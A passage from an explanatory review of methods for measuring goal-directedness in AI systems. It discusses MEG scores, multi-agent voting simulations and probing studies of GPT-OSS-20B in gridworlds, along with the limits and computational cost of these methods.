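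Scoring agents one at a time can also miss a goal that belongs to a group. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic tries to predict the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part is trying to maximise the real reward, but the pair behaves as if it were. Kenton and colleagues found two agents in this system and suggested that a simpler model with one agent would also be accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the two-agent model.

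They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well treating each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. They compared this with a baseline prediction that pollution levels would stay the same.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
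|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the costs they impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Like MEG, this test compares a prediction based on goals with one made without them, and the result is a matter of degree. But it also covers changes in the citizens' preferences, which a MEG score for one fixed set of policies would not.

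Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against objectivity on the grounds that several goal-based explanations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. The actor-critic system fits this description, since it contains two agents in one model and one in another. But the voting results show that such models can also fail, and that the failure doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. With several agents, though, evaluators also have to agree on whether to hold the others' policies fixed.

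Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe how systems behave in realistic simulations without first attributing goals to them. They acknowledge that people may use AI agents differently in the future, which could make today's simulations irrelevant.

### Looking inside the system

MEG gives the same score to any two systems with the same policy, however differently they work inside. A score therefore cannot show whether a mistake comes from a weak goal or from a false belief about the world. Arghal and colleagues studied this problem by combining behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B with an analysis of its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

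Their behavioural tests included grids with a key, with about 100 runs for each kind of grid:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model had no trouble fetching a key it needed. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of its moves were optimal, and 75 percent of the rest were towards the key. In a grid with two paths, it usually took the one with the key. Its success rate in that grid was four percentage points lower, which could be chance given the number of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

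A MEG score for reaching the goal would not reflect an agent's preference between two equally short paths. If we treat the choice of path as a single decision and make the key the target, an agent that takes the key 67.3 percent of the time scores about 0.06. An evaluator would find this preference only after thinking of the key as a possible target.

To study how the model represents the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The better type of probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it was less reliable about walls. The model thus seems to encode a rough map of the grid.

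They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 percent were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from a false picture of the grid and not from weak goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the errors would be optimal on an arbitrary wrong map. That share could be large, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid. The real grid also predicted the moves better overall, with about 87 percent optimal.

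The activations also contained information about future moves. After the model finished its written reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent before the reasoning and 25 percent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, although the probe got all the first five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time. During reasoning, the activations seem to shift from representing the overall route to representing the next step.

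None of this proves that the decoded map or plan causes the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the action. Replacing a single layer at the positions where they had trained the probes had no effect.

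Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests that one probe may not work on every network. It is weaker evidence against the approach of Arghal and colleagues, who studied the activations of a single network.

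MacDermott and colleagues planned to compute MEG with a utility function that takes the network's hidden states, the activations in its intermediate layers, as input. The score would then measure how well one can predict the network's actions by assuming that it tries to bring about certain hidden states, such as the one that occurs when it detects cheese. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a score.

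Defining utility functions over a network's hidden states may be less powerful than it sounds. If the network has no memory and sees the whole environment, its hidden state depends only on the state of the environment. Any utility function over hidden states is then also a utility function over environment states, so using hidden states cannot raise the highest possible score. The advantage would have to come from limiting the utility functions, for example to simple linear functions of the hidden states, which would favour goals the network represents simply over arbitrary goals that merely fit its behaviour. A language model agent poses another problem because it can reread its earlier moves. If its hidden states record those moves and what it saw before each one, a flexible enough utility function will give any deterministic policy the maximum score.

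### Access to the environment and the cost of the calculation

MacDermott and colleagues list the need to run other policies in the environment as a limitation of MEG, because recordings of the system alone are not enough to compute it.

Suppose someone records which way the 80 percent mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese, but not which side the cheese is on. The mouse gets the cheese 80 percent of the time whether it goes left or right, so the direction seems to make no difference, which would imply a score of zero. Running a random policy shows that random moves get the cheese only half of the time. The 80 and 50 percent success rates together give the correct score of 0.193.

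Running other policies is easy in a gridworld but may be unacceptable elsewhere. For a content recommender, it could mean showing random posts to real people, and nobody would let a random policy control a power station. In such cases the evaluator needs a simulation, and any errors in it will carry over into the score.

The amount of computation also rises quickly as variables are added to the environment. For each value of β, soft value iteration goes through every state at every time step. Adding ten on-off switches to CliffWorld's 40 squares would give 40,960 states, and adding 50 would give about 45 quadrillion. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the soft values and expected utilities by sampling or other approximate methods. The resulting score could be too high if the approximate predictor is less random than it should be and happens to match some of the system's habits.

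The formula given earlier for deterministic grids avoids this difficulty by using only the success rates of the system and of random choice. But random choice may almost never succeed. If it succeeds once in a billion episodes, estimating its success rate directly takes several billion episodes. Suppose a software assistant has to press the correct one of 50 buttons 100 times in a row. Random pressing would never succeed in practice. A perfect assistant's score is still easy to calculate as 100 log 50, or 391 nats, because only one sequence works. In most real software many sequences work, so the evaluator would have to estimate what share of all possible sequences succeed.
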